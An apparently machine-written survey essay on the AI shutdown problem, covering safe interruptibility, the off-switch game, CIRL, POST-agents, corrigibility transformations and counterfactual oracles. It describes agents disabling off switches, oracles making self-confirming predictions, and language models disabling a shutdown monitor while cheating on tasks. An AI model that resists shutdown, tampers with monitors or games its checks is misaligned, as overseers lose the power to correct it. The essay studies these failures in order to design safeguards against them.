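In that theorem's example, the agent can be in one of two places, and a reward's value halves with each step the agent waits for it. Staying in the first place earns 0.9 a step, for a total of 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8. Moving to the second place and staying there earns 1 a step, for a total of 2. But people can interrupt the agent there, making it take an action that earns 0. If they do so at least half the time, moving is worth no more than 1.75.

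A safely interruptible agent moves anyway, because it chooses as if nobody would interrupt it. An agent that maximises the reward it will actually get stays at the first location, where nobody can interrupt it. Avoiding interruption therefore still earns more reward, and the safely interruptible agent forgoes that extra reward only because its estimates leave interruptions out.

Orseau and Armstrong also extended their result to an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offered it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. This agent plans ahead as though its chosen actions always happen, so it has no reason to avoid interruptions. Like an agent with effective disbelief, it also doesn't prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that if people interrupt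 an agent at 2am every night, it should deal with its unfinished tasks beforehand, and that this may need "a completely different solution".

Press reports credited the safe interruptibility paper with more than it had proved. In response, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, pointed out in *Interruptibility* (2017) that the method only changes what happens after an actual interruption. An AI that works out in advance that shutdown would keep it from its goal can resist before anyone has interrupted it, and it would have no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible. The objection applies to any agent whose plans take its own off switch into account, and a capable agent would probably find out that it had one.

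Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy could be made safe too. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved that an algorithm that looks for the policy with the highest total reward will find the one that is best given the interruptions. Such an algorithm has an incentive to hide from supervisors or disable an off switch. Algorithms built on the Q-learning rule have no such incentive, whatever changes people make to their actions. But they also ignore changes that designers would want them to notice, so a robot trained this way won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

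### A test in a small warehouse

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested interruption on two learning agents. The off-switch environment is a small grid representing a warehouse. The agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The direct route passes through a narrow corridor where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but reaching it makes the route longer.

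According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test, the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour to the button takes 12. An agent that goes direct gets 42 if it is not interrupted and about −100 if it is, for an average of −29. An agent that presses the button always gets 38, so the reward strongly favours pressing it. The researchers also scored safety separately, counting only episodes without an interruption, but did not show the agents this score. On that measure, the direct route scores 42 and the detour 38.

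"AI Safety Gridworlds" trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button that disables interruptions. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts.

Rainbow's good result depended on which action it learned from. During an interruption, the agent might choose to go left while the environment replaced that action with "up", which kept it where it was. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from "up", the action that took effect. Otherwise it would have learned from records in which going left didn't move it.

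They had expected the two agents to differ because A2C learns "on-policy", from the value of the policy it is following, while Rainbow can learn about one policy while following another. Langlois and Everitt showed that this distinction doesn't predict whether an agent will ignore interruptions. One version of Sarsa learns on-policy and still ignores them, because it values each situation by what the agent would have done there rather than by what the interruption made it do.

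### Deferring to someone who knows better

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, gives the agent a positive reason to keep its off switch. A robot wants to maximise a person's utility but isn't sure what the person wants. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling the switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
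- It can defer, which means announcing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person, who knows which. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, the same as switching off. If the robot defers, the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

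The robot has a reason to defer even when it is fairly confident that the action is good. If it thinks this is 90% likely, acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9. Theorem 1 of the paper states that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for free information, which can't lower the expected value of a decision.

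Under utility indifference, the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from a press that its action would have been bad. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery shouldn't have an off switch the child can use, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is unlikely to make a good decision.

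If the person in the example with +10 and −10 makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, the robot's best option depends on how confident it is that the action is good.

| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a person who errs 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

At 99% confidence, the robot does not defer to the person. In this example, a robot that leans towards acting defers only if the person's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. If the robot is 99% confident that the action is bad, deferring to the same person is worth −0.4, so it switches itself off without asking.

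The paper's own model is more forgiving, because its person errs mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is:

σ² × R − |μ| × C

R measures how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. C is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain about the action's value, and less reason when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad, or when the person's choices have little to do with that value.

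Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. A robot with several possible actions has to choose which one to propose, and if it has no information about the person's wishes, it will often propose a poor one. In the paper's simulations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it more deferential than that reduces its value, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

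Smitha Milli and colleagues found a similar conflict, as *The Veto Variable* recounts. When people make mistakes, an agent that works out what they want can serve them better than one that follows their orders. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch when the person is imperfect. Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient to stop a robot from doing this, since the robot in the table still has a 1% doubt when it bypasses the person.

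### People who know less than the robot

The game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but still assumes the person is perfectly rational.

In one example, an AI helps someone delete files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI has obtained code for the task and knows which version it was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

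| Computer | Old code | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always defers, a person with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code and refuses, which yields 0. A person with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees, so the average payoff is 1. The AI can do better by running old code without asking and deferring only when the code is new. The four payoffs are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 1.75. The best policy for both of them therefore has the AI bypass the off switch half the time.

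If the AI could tell the person which code it had, the person would choose correctly in every case, and always deferring would be worth (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can pass on all its information. An AI that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer.

Between these extremes, some obvious remedies can make the AI defer less often. These include giving the person more information, giving the AI less, and letting the two exchange a limited number of messages. More information or communication never lowers the value the two can achieve together, but the best plan it makes possible may leave more decisions to the AI.

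The AI that deletes files isn't misbehaving, since the person gains 0.75 on average when bypassed. But an observer who sees an AI avoid its off switch can't easily tell whether it is acting on better knowledge or on a mistaken idea of what people want. The model also makes the problem easier by assuming that the person never errs, that asking has no downside, and that the AI's goal is exactly the person's.

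### Errors in the reward or the prior

Soares and colleagues had already objected in 2015 that uncertainty about values doesn't help if the error lies in how the agent learns them. Ryan Carey constructed examples of this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, an AI infers a person's goal from what the person does.

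In Carey's first game, the AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal chance. The person knows which and advises the AI. But in 10% of games, a programmer's sign error makes the AI score the risky action at 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person advises, because both scores are greater than 1. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since they can never gain more than 2, the game's expected value is negative however well they advise.

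A shutdown instruction doesn't help if the AI decides for itself whether to follow it. The instruction may convince the faulty AI that the risky action has its second value, but because of the sign error, the AI believes that value is 54. It is still uncertain about the person's goal and still learns from what the person says, but it draws the wrong conclusion.

A wrong prior (the probabilities the AI starts with) can cause the same trouble. If the robot in the off-switch game gives no probability to the action being worth −10, it will interpret every press of the switch as a mistake. Even if it thinks the person errs only once in a thousand times, deferring is worth 9.99 and acting is worth 10, so it disables the switch. Theorem 1 assumes the robot's prior is correct, so it doesn't cover this case.

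Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard against faulty models. The AI obeys for a trial period while checking whether its model predicts the person's instructions, and continues to obey if the predictions are poor. Carey's counterexample is an AI that can't tell a good action from a bad one. It sees the person choose what it takes to be the same action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then performs the bad one forever, which means it never shuts down if the good action was shutting down.

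Carey then tried hard-coding the AI to obey the shutdown instruction. The person can now advise the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI ignores the advice. This policy has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, but it works only if the AI has to pass through a state where the person can press the button. If the faulty AI can avoid that state, it does, and the expected value is negative again. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because an AI with the correct goal then also shuts down and achieves nothing.

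Carey tested the naive version of utility indifference, which gives the AI only the value it expects at the button. Suppose the faulty AI expects 54 there. If going around the button is worth 53.9, the AI stays on the ordinary route and people can stop it, but at 54.1 it avoids the button and the person loses 50. Carey thinks a slight gain from going around is just as realistic as a slight loss, because the AI might find another use for the button's parts or computing power.

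Designers could instead set the reward equal to the value of the best way to avoid the button. The AI would then be indifferent, and its choice would be undefined. Letting the person break ties doesn't help much, because the AI would be indifferent whenever it could shut down, so the person would have to make all its decisions.

Carey invented his probabilities, so they are not evidence of how often such errors occur. But people need a shutdown button when other precautions have failed, and in the off-switch game, whether the button works depends on the AI having the right prior and reward function. He recommends a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for programmers to verify. The AI would also need a slight incentive to keep the module, even when the rest of the system contained serious errors. Carey thought such a system was feasible but did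 not build one.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, use those sources to learn what the person wants, and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky developed this into a general objection, the *Problem of fully updated deference*.

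Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the off-switch game with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, its programmer reaches for the off switch, which rules out blue paperclips and leaves the other two theories equally likely. Making red paperclips, staples or a mixture would now achieve half of the best possible score on average. If people would achieve 60% of the best score by pursuing their own aims after a shutdown, the AI should let them switch it off.

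But the AI could also resist, find out which theory is right, and achieve nearly 100%. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist from the start. If its theories include what people really want, it will at least end up pursuing the right goal. Otherwise, it will make paperclips even after learning everything it can about people.

If designers made the right goal impossible to learn, they would also remove the AI's reason to accept human control. The AI values that control only because what people do depends on which goal is right, and that same dependence lets the AI learn the goal by watching them. If people's behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, the AI can probably find a compromise between the remaining goals that scores better than anything people would do. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it acts on the average of the remaining goals, just like an agent with a fixed utility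 function.

Stuart Russell, a co-inventor of the off-switch game, replied to Astral Codex Ten that the argument misunderstands the proposal. An AI would become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero. As long as the AI is unsure whether people would allow an action, it will ask first. It will also ask before it keeps observing, unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless. Russell added that if the AI learned a slightly wrong goal and people still got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably be far better off than without its help.

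Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that under any learning rule anyone can now write, the average of the AI's remaining theories would be far from what people value, and that maximising it would be disastrous. A perfect rule would produce an AI that people never needed to switch off, but if the programmers left out one line of that rule, the AI would not let them put it back.

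*Astral Codex Ten* identifies the central question as whether the AI can end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell's reply works if the AI's theories of human values include the true one, because the AI then learns from a press of the off switch that people would be better off with it switched off, and resisting would score badly by its own standards. The reply doesn't address Carey's sign error, which makes the AI misread the press. The 99.9% figure also doesn't settle how much harm a small error does, since Russell's example assumes that people lose only 0.1%, while Yudkowsky claims that a small error in the learning rule could make them lose everything.

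## Designs that give up one of the original requirements

Soares and colleagues suspected in 2015 that a solution to the shutdown problem might have to abandon utility maximisation. One part of it that could be dropped is the assumption, used in Thornley's second theorem, that the agent's preferences are complete. Roughly, this means that when the agent has no preference between two options, a small improvement to either one creates a preference. An agent with complete preferences that compares short lives with long lives, each containing 0 to 5 discoveries, can therefore lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs.

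Thornley (2025) gives up completeness in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. Under Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. In the example, it would prefer more discoveries to fewer when comparing two short lives or two long ones, and would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs of one short and one long life.

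### Comparing only lives of the same length

Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No utility function can represent these choices, because it would have to give pistachio the same value as each mint flavour while giving the two mint flavours different values.

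An agent can rarely choose the length of its life, but its actions change how likely each length is. Suppose that leaving the shutdown button alone is worth 4 in a short life and 10 in a long one. Blocking the button takes effort, which lowers those values to 3 and 9, but it cuts the chance of a short life from 50% to 10%. An expected utility maximiser blocks the button, because the expected value of blocking it is 8.4 and that of leaving it alone is 7. A POST-agent compares only lives of the same length, so it leaves the button alone, which is worth more at both lengths.

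Thornley argues that POST and some further conditions produce an agent that maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. The agent behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. This holds even if its only goal is to make paperclips, so designers don't have to get its other preferences right. By contrast, an agent trained to dislike resisting shutdown has to learn what counts as resistance, for example that avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts but avoiding it by satisfying the user doesn't.

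An agent that ignores those probabilities must accept some bad bets, because it satisfies what Audere's 2023 proof calls weak indifference. For example, if it gives short and long lives equal weight when a short life is 99% likely, it will accept a bet that pays 3 after a long life and loses 2 after a short one, for an average loss of 1.95. Hudson (2026) makes a related objection in *Corrigibility Transformation*, that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed.

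The problem with the coin and the arm can also recur. Suppose the agent gives long lives a fixed weight of 0.9 and averages over whichever cases turn out to be long. Watching the coin is worth 5. If an arm shuts the agent down early after tails, the coin landed heads in every long life, and the plan is worth about 9.

Thornley also sets aside the requirement about subagents and aims only at an agent that lets people shut it down. An agent can be neutral about how long it runs and still build a machine that resists shutdown. It wouldn't go to the trouble of hiding that machine just to delay its own shutdown, so people might notice the machine more easily.

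Another worry is that the agent would complete its preferences to protect itself from bad trades. Someone with the ice cream preferences above might swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off than they started. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing plain mint once it has given up the chocolate chips. Some philosophers call this irrational because the agent's choice then depends on its past, but for an engineer it only matters whether a machine can do it.

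### Training an agent to choose at random

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a way to train this behaviour. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins. In one grid, a round lasted 4 steps, or 8 if the agent moved onto a button that delayed shutdown. The most valuable coin the agent could reach was worth 2 in a short round and 3 in a long one.

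Ordinary training would teach the agent to press the button every time. The new reward instead counts each coin as a fraction of the most the agent could have collected in a round of that length, so either coin counts as 1. It then multiplies the result by

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how many earlier rounds had the same length, i is the number of the current round, and k is how many lengths are available.

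Suppose λ is 0.25 and there are two rounds. The multiplier is 1 in the first round. In the second, it is 0.5 if the agent repeats the length and 2 if it changes. An agent that always picks the same length gets 1.5. It can't plan to alternate, because it can't tell which round it is in. Its best policy is to choose at random with equal odds, which earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.25 on average. The researchers proved that any policy that maximises this reward is both "useful", meaning it collects as much as possible for each length, and "neutral", meaning it picks every length equally often.

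The agents learned to be useful and neutral in the grids and didn't need many more training rounds than agents with an ordinary reward. They used REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Safe interruptibility doesn't work with algorithms of this type.

An agent that has learned to choose trajectory lengths at random might also decide at random whether to resist a real shutdown. Thornley and colleagues reply that a deployed agent chooses between gambles, each of which could result in many different lengths. They argue that POST, together with other conditions they expect advanced agents to meet, implies that the agent will never sacrifice anything to change the odds of each length.

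Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to language models. They tested two models, Qwen and Llama, in situations unlike those in training, where a model could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Cullen and colleagues report that training roughly halved the average probability of doing so, from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

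This is progress, but a neutral agent would never pay. A model that pays 23% of the time will almost certainly pay at least once in twenty independent chances.

Thorstad objects that neutrality wastes too much. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life and 100 in a long one. A neutral agent presses the delay button half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets a perfect score for usefulness because it is compared only with agents whose lives were equally long. Thorstad compares this to the reasoning of someone who concludes that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they would be better off not having paid. That reasoning ignores how not paying affects the chance of jail.

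Thornley and colleagues chose this measure deliberately, because rewarding total coins would teach the agent to prefer long lives. The loss Thorstad describes is therefore what the design gives up for safety. How much that matters depends on how often an agent's job requires it to keep itself running.

### Letting the agent refuse for free

Hudson keeps an agent that maximises a reward but no longer has it plan for future rewards. The method applies to any change to the agent's goal, and treats shutdown as one such change. It has three steps:

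1. Every action comes in two versions, one that refuses any update people request and one that accepts it. Refusing takes no effort, so the agent has no reason to spend anything on preventing requests.
2. The agent's reward for an action is a prediction of how much the action would achieve under the original goal if the agent refused updates. It gets this reward immediately, whether it refuses or accepts, and cares about nothing later.
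3. The accepting version earns a small bonus.

The warehouse test from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, with its risky direct route and its detour to disable the interruption, shows the effect. With a bonus of 1, the values become:

| Choice | Original goal | After the transformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 42 | 42 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | −29 | 43 |
| Detour, refuse shutdown | 38 | 38 |
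| Detour, accept shutdown | 38 | 39 |

The agent takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. It also has no incentive to use an arm that presses the button after tails, because it values that plan as if it would then refuse to shut down and be left with the tails outcome.

Hudson claims that this meets all the 2015 requirements except the one about subagents, which needs an extension. One theorem shows that the transformation doesn't reduce performance before people request an update. Another shows that designers have to give up rewarding the agent for results, and reward it for the action it selects instead, if it has a rich enough set of actions and the chance of an interruption midway through an action must never change its choices.

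Hudson argues that earlier designs rely on assumptions that are too strong. The off-switch game requires an AI whose goal is already to maximise a person's utility. Safe interruptibility works only if the world model leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals, and Hudson finds a similar restriction in a later design by Holtman.

But the new design shares a weakness with the repairs based on do(). The agent bases its choices on what would happen if it refused to shut down, and people who see an AI refuse may cut its power. If manipulating them beforehand would prevent that, the agent has a reason to do so, even though it is going to accept the shutdown. Hudson's method protects only designated channels. In one of the tests, the grid also contained a shutdown signal outside those channels, and the agent was meant to disable it. The guarantee also depends on the agent losing something by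 interfering, because an agent that could disable a designated channel without loss would have no reason not to.

The extension for subagents also lets the agent refuse updates to them without penalty, but penalizes it for creating a subagent that isn't corrigible by more than it could possibly gain. Designers have to list the actions that count as creating one. Hudson doesn't define that list in general, but suggests starting with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The list might not include creating machinery software that ignores the shutdown button, in which case the agent would still leave out the shutdown feature to gain 0.01. Soares and colleagues had rejected penalties for tampering because of this kind of gap.

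In the grid test, a signal on the designated channel arrived 90% of the time. Transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, or 92% when the other signal was already off. No other type of agent reached 10%. Agents that could not refuse shutdown usually went to disable the signal first. In a second test, where agents picked fruit and could accept a new goal, giving them a large reward for updates worked about as well as the transformation.

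Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but this fell to 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal. They still cheated in 92% of cases. This is weaker evidence than training the models on the goal would give, because they only followed a description of it.

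### Five values in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, blames the earlier failures on putting everything into a single stream of rewards. A no-go proposition supports this. It concerns an agent that adds up its rewards, giving later ones less weight, in a world with three features:

- The agent can switch itself off, after which it gets 0 forever.
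- It can tamper with its rewards, replacing them all with a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

Suppose the highest genuine reward per step is 1, and reward at each step counts for 90% as much as reward at the step before. Honest work then earns at most 10 in total. Tampering to get 2.1 at every step earns 21, and switching off earns 0, so the agent tampers and stays on. If the agent can't tamper but a state worth 1.05 lies beyond a catastrophic one, the agent will pass through the catastrophic state to reach it. Nayebi concludes that no single reward stream can meet all five requirements in every world of this kind.

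The calculation assumes that shutdown is always worth 0, as in the fixed-reward scheme, so its conclusion doesn't extend to an agent that gets a compensating reward. Not every maximiser has an incentive to tamper, either. Holtman's agent judges changes to its reward function by its current function, under which a constant reward of 2.1 has no value.

Nayebi's alternative gives five values separate scores and weights them so that each safety value overrides the agent's task. The following weights satisfy the conditions if the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the impact penalty is either 0 or 1.

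| Value | Score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 7 |
| Access to the off switch | 0, minus any change in the chance that the switch works | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| Low impact | 0, minus a penalty for changing what the agent could achieve | 3 |
| Usefulness | the value of the task | 1 |

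An agent that waits for approval gets at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if everything else goes wrong, while acting alone gets it at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so it always waits. Nayebi's first theorem proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, the agent's best policy is to wait, tell the truth, keep its impact low and then be as useful as possible. This holds whatever the person knows, so the agent doesn't bypass the switch in the cases where Garber and colleagues' AI does.

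This design is safe because the agent must ask before every action, which limits it to what people have time to approve. The agent can also still persuade people while telling the truth. Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can omit crucial information, and under the fifth value, the agent picks the true message that best serves its task. If designers have misjudged the value of the task, the agent will look for true statements that get a harmful action approved, unless the impact penalty happens to rule them out.

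It is also doubtful that the design works because it separates the values. The agent maximises their weighted sum, a single number. The theorems about the design don't consider an agent that could gain by replacing that number with a larger one, so they don't show that the five values would survive the tampering in the no-go proposition.

Another theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that build subagents, each of which inherits the same five values. It allows for errors in learning the values and in planning, but its conditions are strict. Each safety margin must be greater than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible reward in a round and γ is how much the next round counts compared with this one. M is more than four times the weight on low impact, and the margin for low impact is smaller than that weight, so γ must be below 1/9, which means the agent hardly plans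 ahead. Nayebi suggests capping rewards for agents that look further ahead.

The guarantee also weakens quickly over time. With γ at 0.1, the formula for the chance of a violation within ten rounds multiplies the errors by more than a billion, so the result is informative only if the errors are almost zero.

Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these rules. If an attacker overwrites the five values, no check is therefore guaranteed to determine whether the altered agent will ever break the rules. Checking its behavior over a limited number of steps remains feasible.

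### Requiring less of the agent

Thorstad changes the problem instead of the agent. In his version, the agent must shut down on request in specified circumstances and must not try to prevent such requests in those cases. It must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The agent may cause a shutdown request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. For arguments about existential risk, the only relevant circumstances are those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

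Thorstad argues that nobody has shown this narrower problem to be hard. Even if survival serves most goals, an existential catastrophe would frustrate many of them, so an agent would not necessarily want to survive by causing one. The experiment in which language models ignored a shutdown warning involved no serious harm, and most of the resistance that persisted after clear instructions came from Grok 4.

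He replies to Thornley's first theorem that it describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog prefers to eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when told to, and a request can change an agent's choice in the same way. The request is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also see a difference between ignoring a request and acting when there was none. Such an agent wouldn't meet the theorem's condition that tampering doesn't matter in itself.

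Thorstad last answers an argument from Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider an agent in a situation that never came up in training, where it can either shut down or move on to states it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for one of those other states produces a function that favours staying on, provided the agent cares enough about the future. With nine such states, every function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't, so if all of them are equally likely, the chance that the agent shuts down is at most one in ten.

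Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one before. Trained models also generalise, so an agent that has learned to honour some requests is more likely to honour an unfamiliar one. We can learn little about real agents from the proof unless training leaves their behaviour in new situations completely undetermined.

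These replies weaken the case that catastrophe is likely, but they don't provide a design. An agent treats a request as evidence of disaster only if it understands the request correctly and cares about the disaster. Carey's AI with the sign error believes the person and does the harmful thing because of what it has learned. Thorstad can reply that a fault this extreme may be rare. A version of the problem that covers only existential catastrophes also doesn't help designers who want to switch off an agent that is merely doing a bad job.

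Allowing the agent to cause shutdown requests brings back a failure of the fixed reward. An agent rewarded too highly for shutting down may do harm to alarm people into pressing the button. Such an agent meets Thorstad's first two conditions, because it shuts down on request and never prevents a request. The only condition it might fail is the requirement to pursue its goals competently. Thornley and colleagues also raise the concern that an AI might do harm to get itself shut down, in response to proposals to make shutdown its main goal. They add that such an AI might do serious harm to ensure that nobody could ever turn it back on.

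## Counterfactual oracles

In 2010 Armstrong expected indifference to be more useful for question-answering systems than for AIs wired to explosives. An oracle is a system that only answers questions or makes predictions. It can still influence events because people act on its answers, though it seems safer than an agent that acts in the world directly.

An oracle that earns reward for accuracy can make its own answers come true by influencing the people who read them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trusted oracle that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The prediction destroys confidence in the company, which goes bankrupt, and the oracle gets its full reward. Such a prediction is self-confirming, because it comes true only when people read it and react.

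### Why accuracy can reward bad outcomes

Armstrong explored this problem with a small model. The oracle predicts a number between −5 and 5, people read it, and their reaction helps determine the outcome. The oracle's loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, so it loses 4 if it predicts 3 and the outcome is 5. Suppose the number is a company's profit in millions of pounds, and that the profit averages 1 if nobody reads a prediction. Some predictions and their effects are:

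| Prediction people read | Average profit | Standard deviation of profit | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The average loss is the squared gap between the prediction and the average profit, plus the square of the standard deviation. The predictions −2 and 4 are both exactly self-confirming, but profits vary much more after a prediction of 4, so −2 has the lower loss. That prediction turns a company that would have made 1 into one that loses 2. A prediction of −2.5 has an even lower loss. It isn't quite self-confirming, but the company then loses 3 for certain, which removes the variance. The loss measures only how well the prediction matches the outcome, so it doesn't penalize the oracle for harming the company.

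Armstrong also included a cheat, the prediction 2.5, which has a loss of zero and stands for an answer that tricks people or hacks the scoring. An oracle that tried all 101 predictions with one decimal place found the cheat and used it from then on. An oracle restricted to the 11 whole numbers couldn't choose 2.5, and settled on −2 or −3.

In another of his examples, a donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks for a prediction of the gift. The donor will give £1 less than the prediction, so the only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The original cheque has no effect on either answer. Armstrong thought real donors rarely behave like this, but expected large effects when a prediction suggests a new course of action. For example, an owner who reads that next year's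 profit will be zero may close the company.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to remove the incentive by separating the answers that people read from the answers that earn a score. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. People ask about something measurable, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle answers.
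2. A random device occasionally erases the answer, so that nobody ever reads it.
3. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read its answer.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting its true expected value for F. One such rule is the negative squared error, −(F − o)².

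An answer can influence people only if they read it, and then I_E is 0, so the reward is 0 whatever the answer brings about. When I_E is 1, nobody has read the answer, so it can't have changed F. The oracle's best answer is therefore the average of F across the cases where the answer is erased, which is 1 in Armstrong's model. The cheat answer, 2.5, earns no reward when people read it and is less accurate when they don't.

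This average is a conditional expectation, which caused the trouble with the coin and the arm. It causes none here because a random device outside the oracle's control determines whether the answer is erased, so the average is the same as under do(erasure). The oracle behaves as though it were certain that nobody would read its answer, which is a form of effective disbelief.

Armstrong and O'Rourke modelled a worst case in which at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that can collect this reward gives that answer. The counterfactual oracle has no reason to, because its reward is fixed at 0 by the time anyone reads the answer. They concluded that the design could work at any level of ability up to superintelligence, as long as the oracle treats each question as a separate task and people take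 certain precautions when they use several oracles. They also assumed that the oracle can't manipulate the scoring system.

### The price of hidden answers

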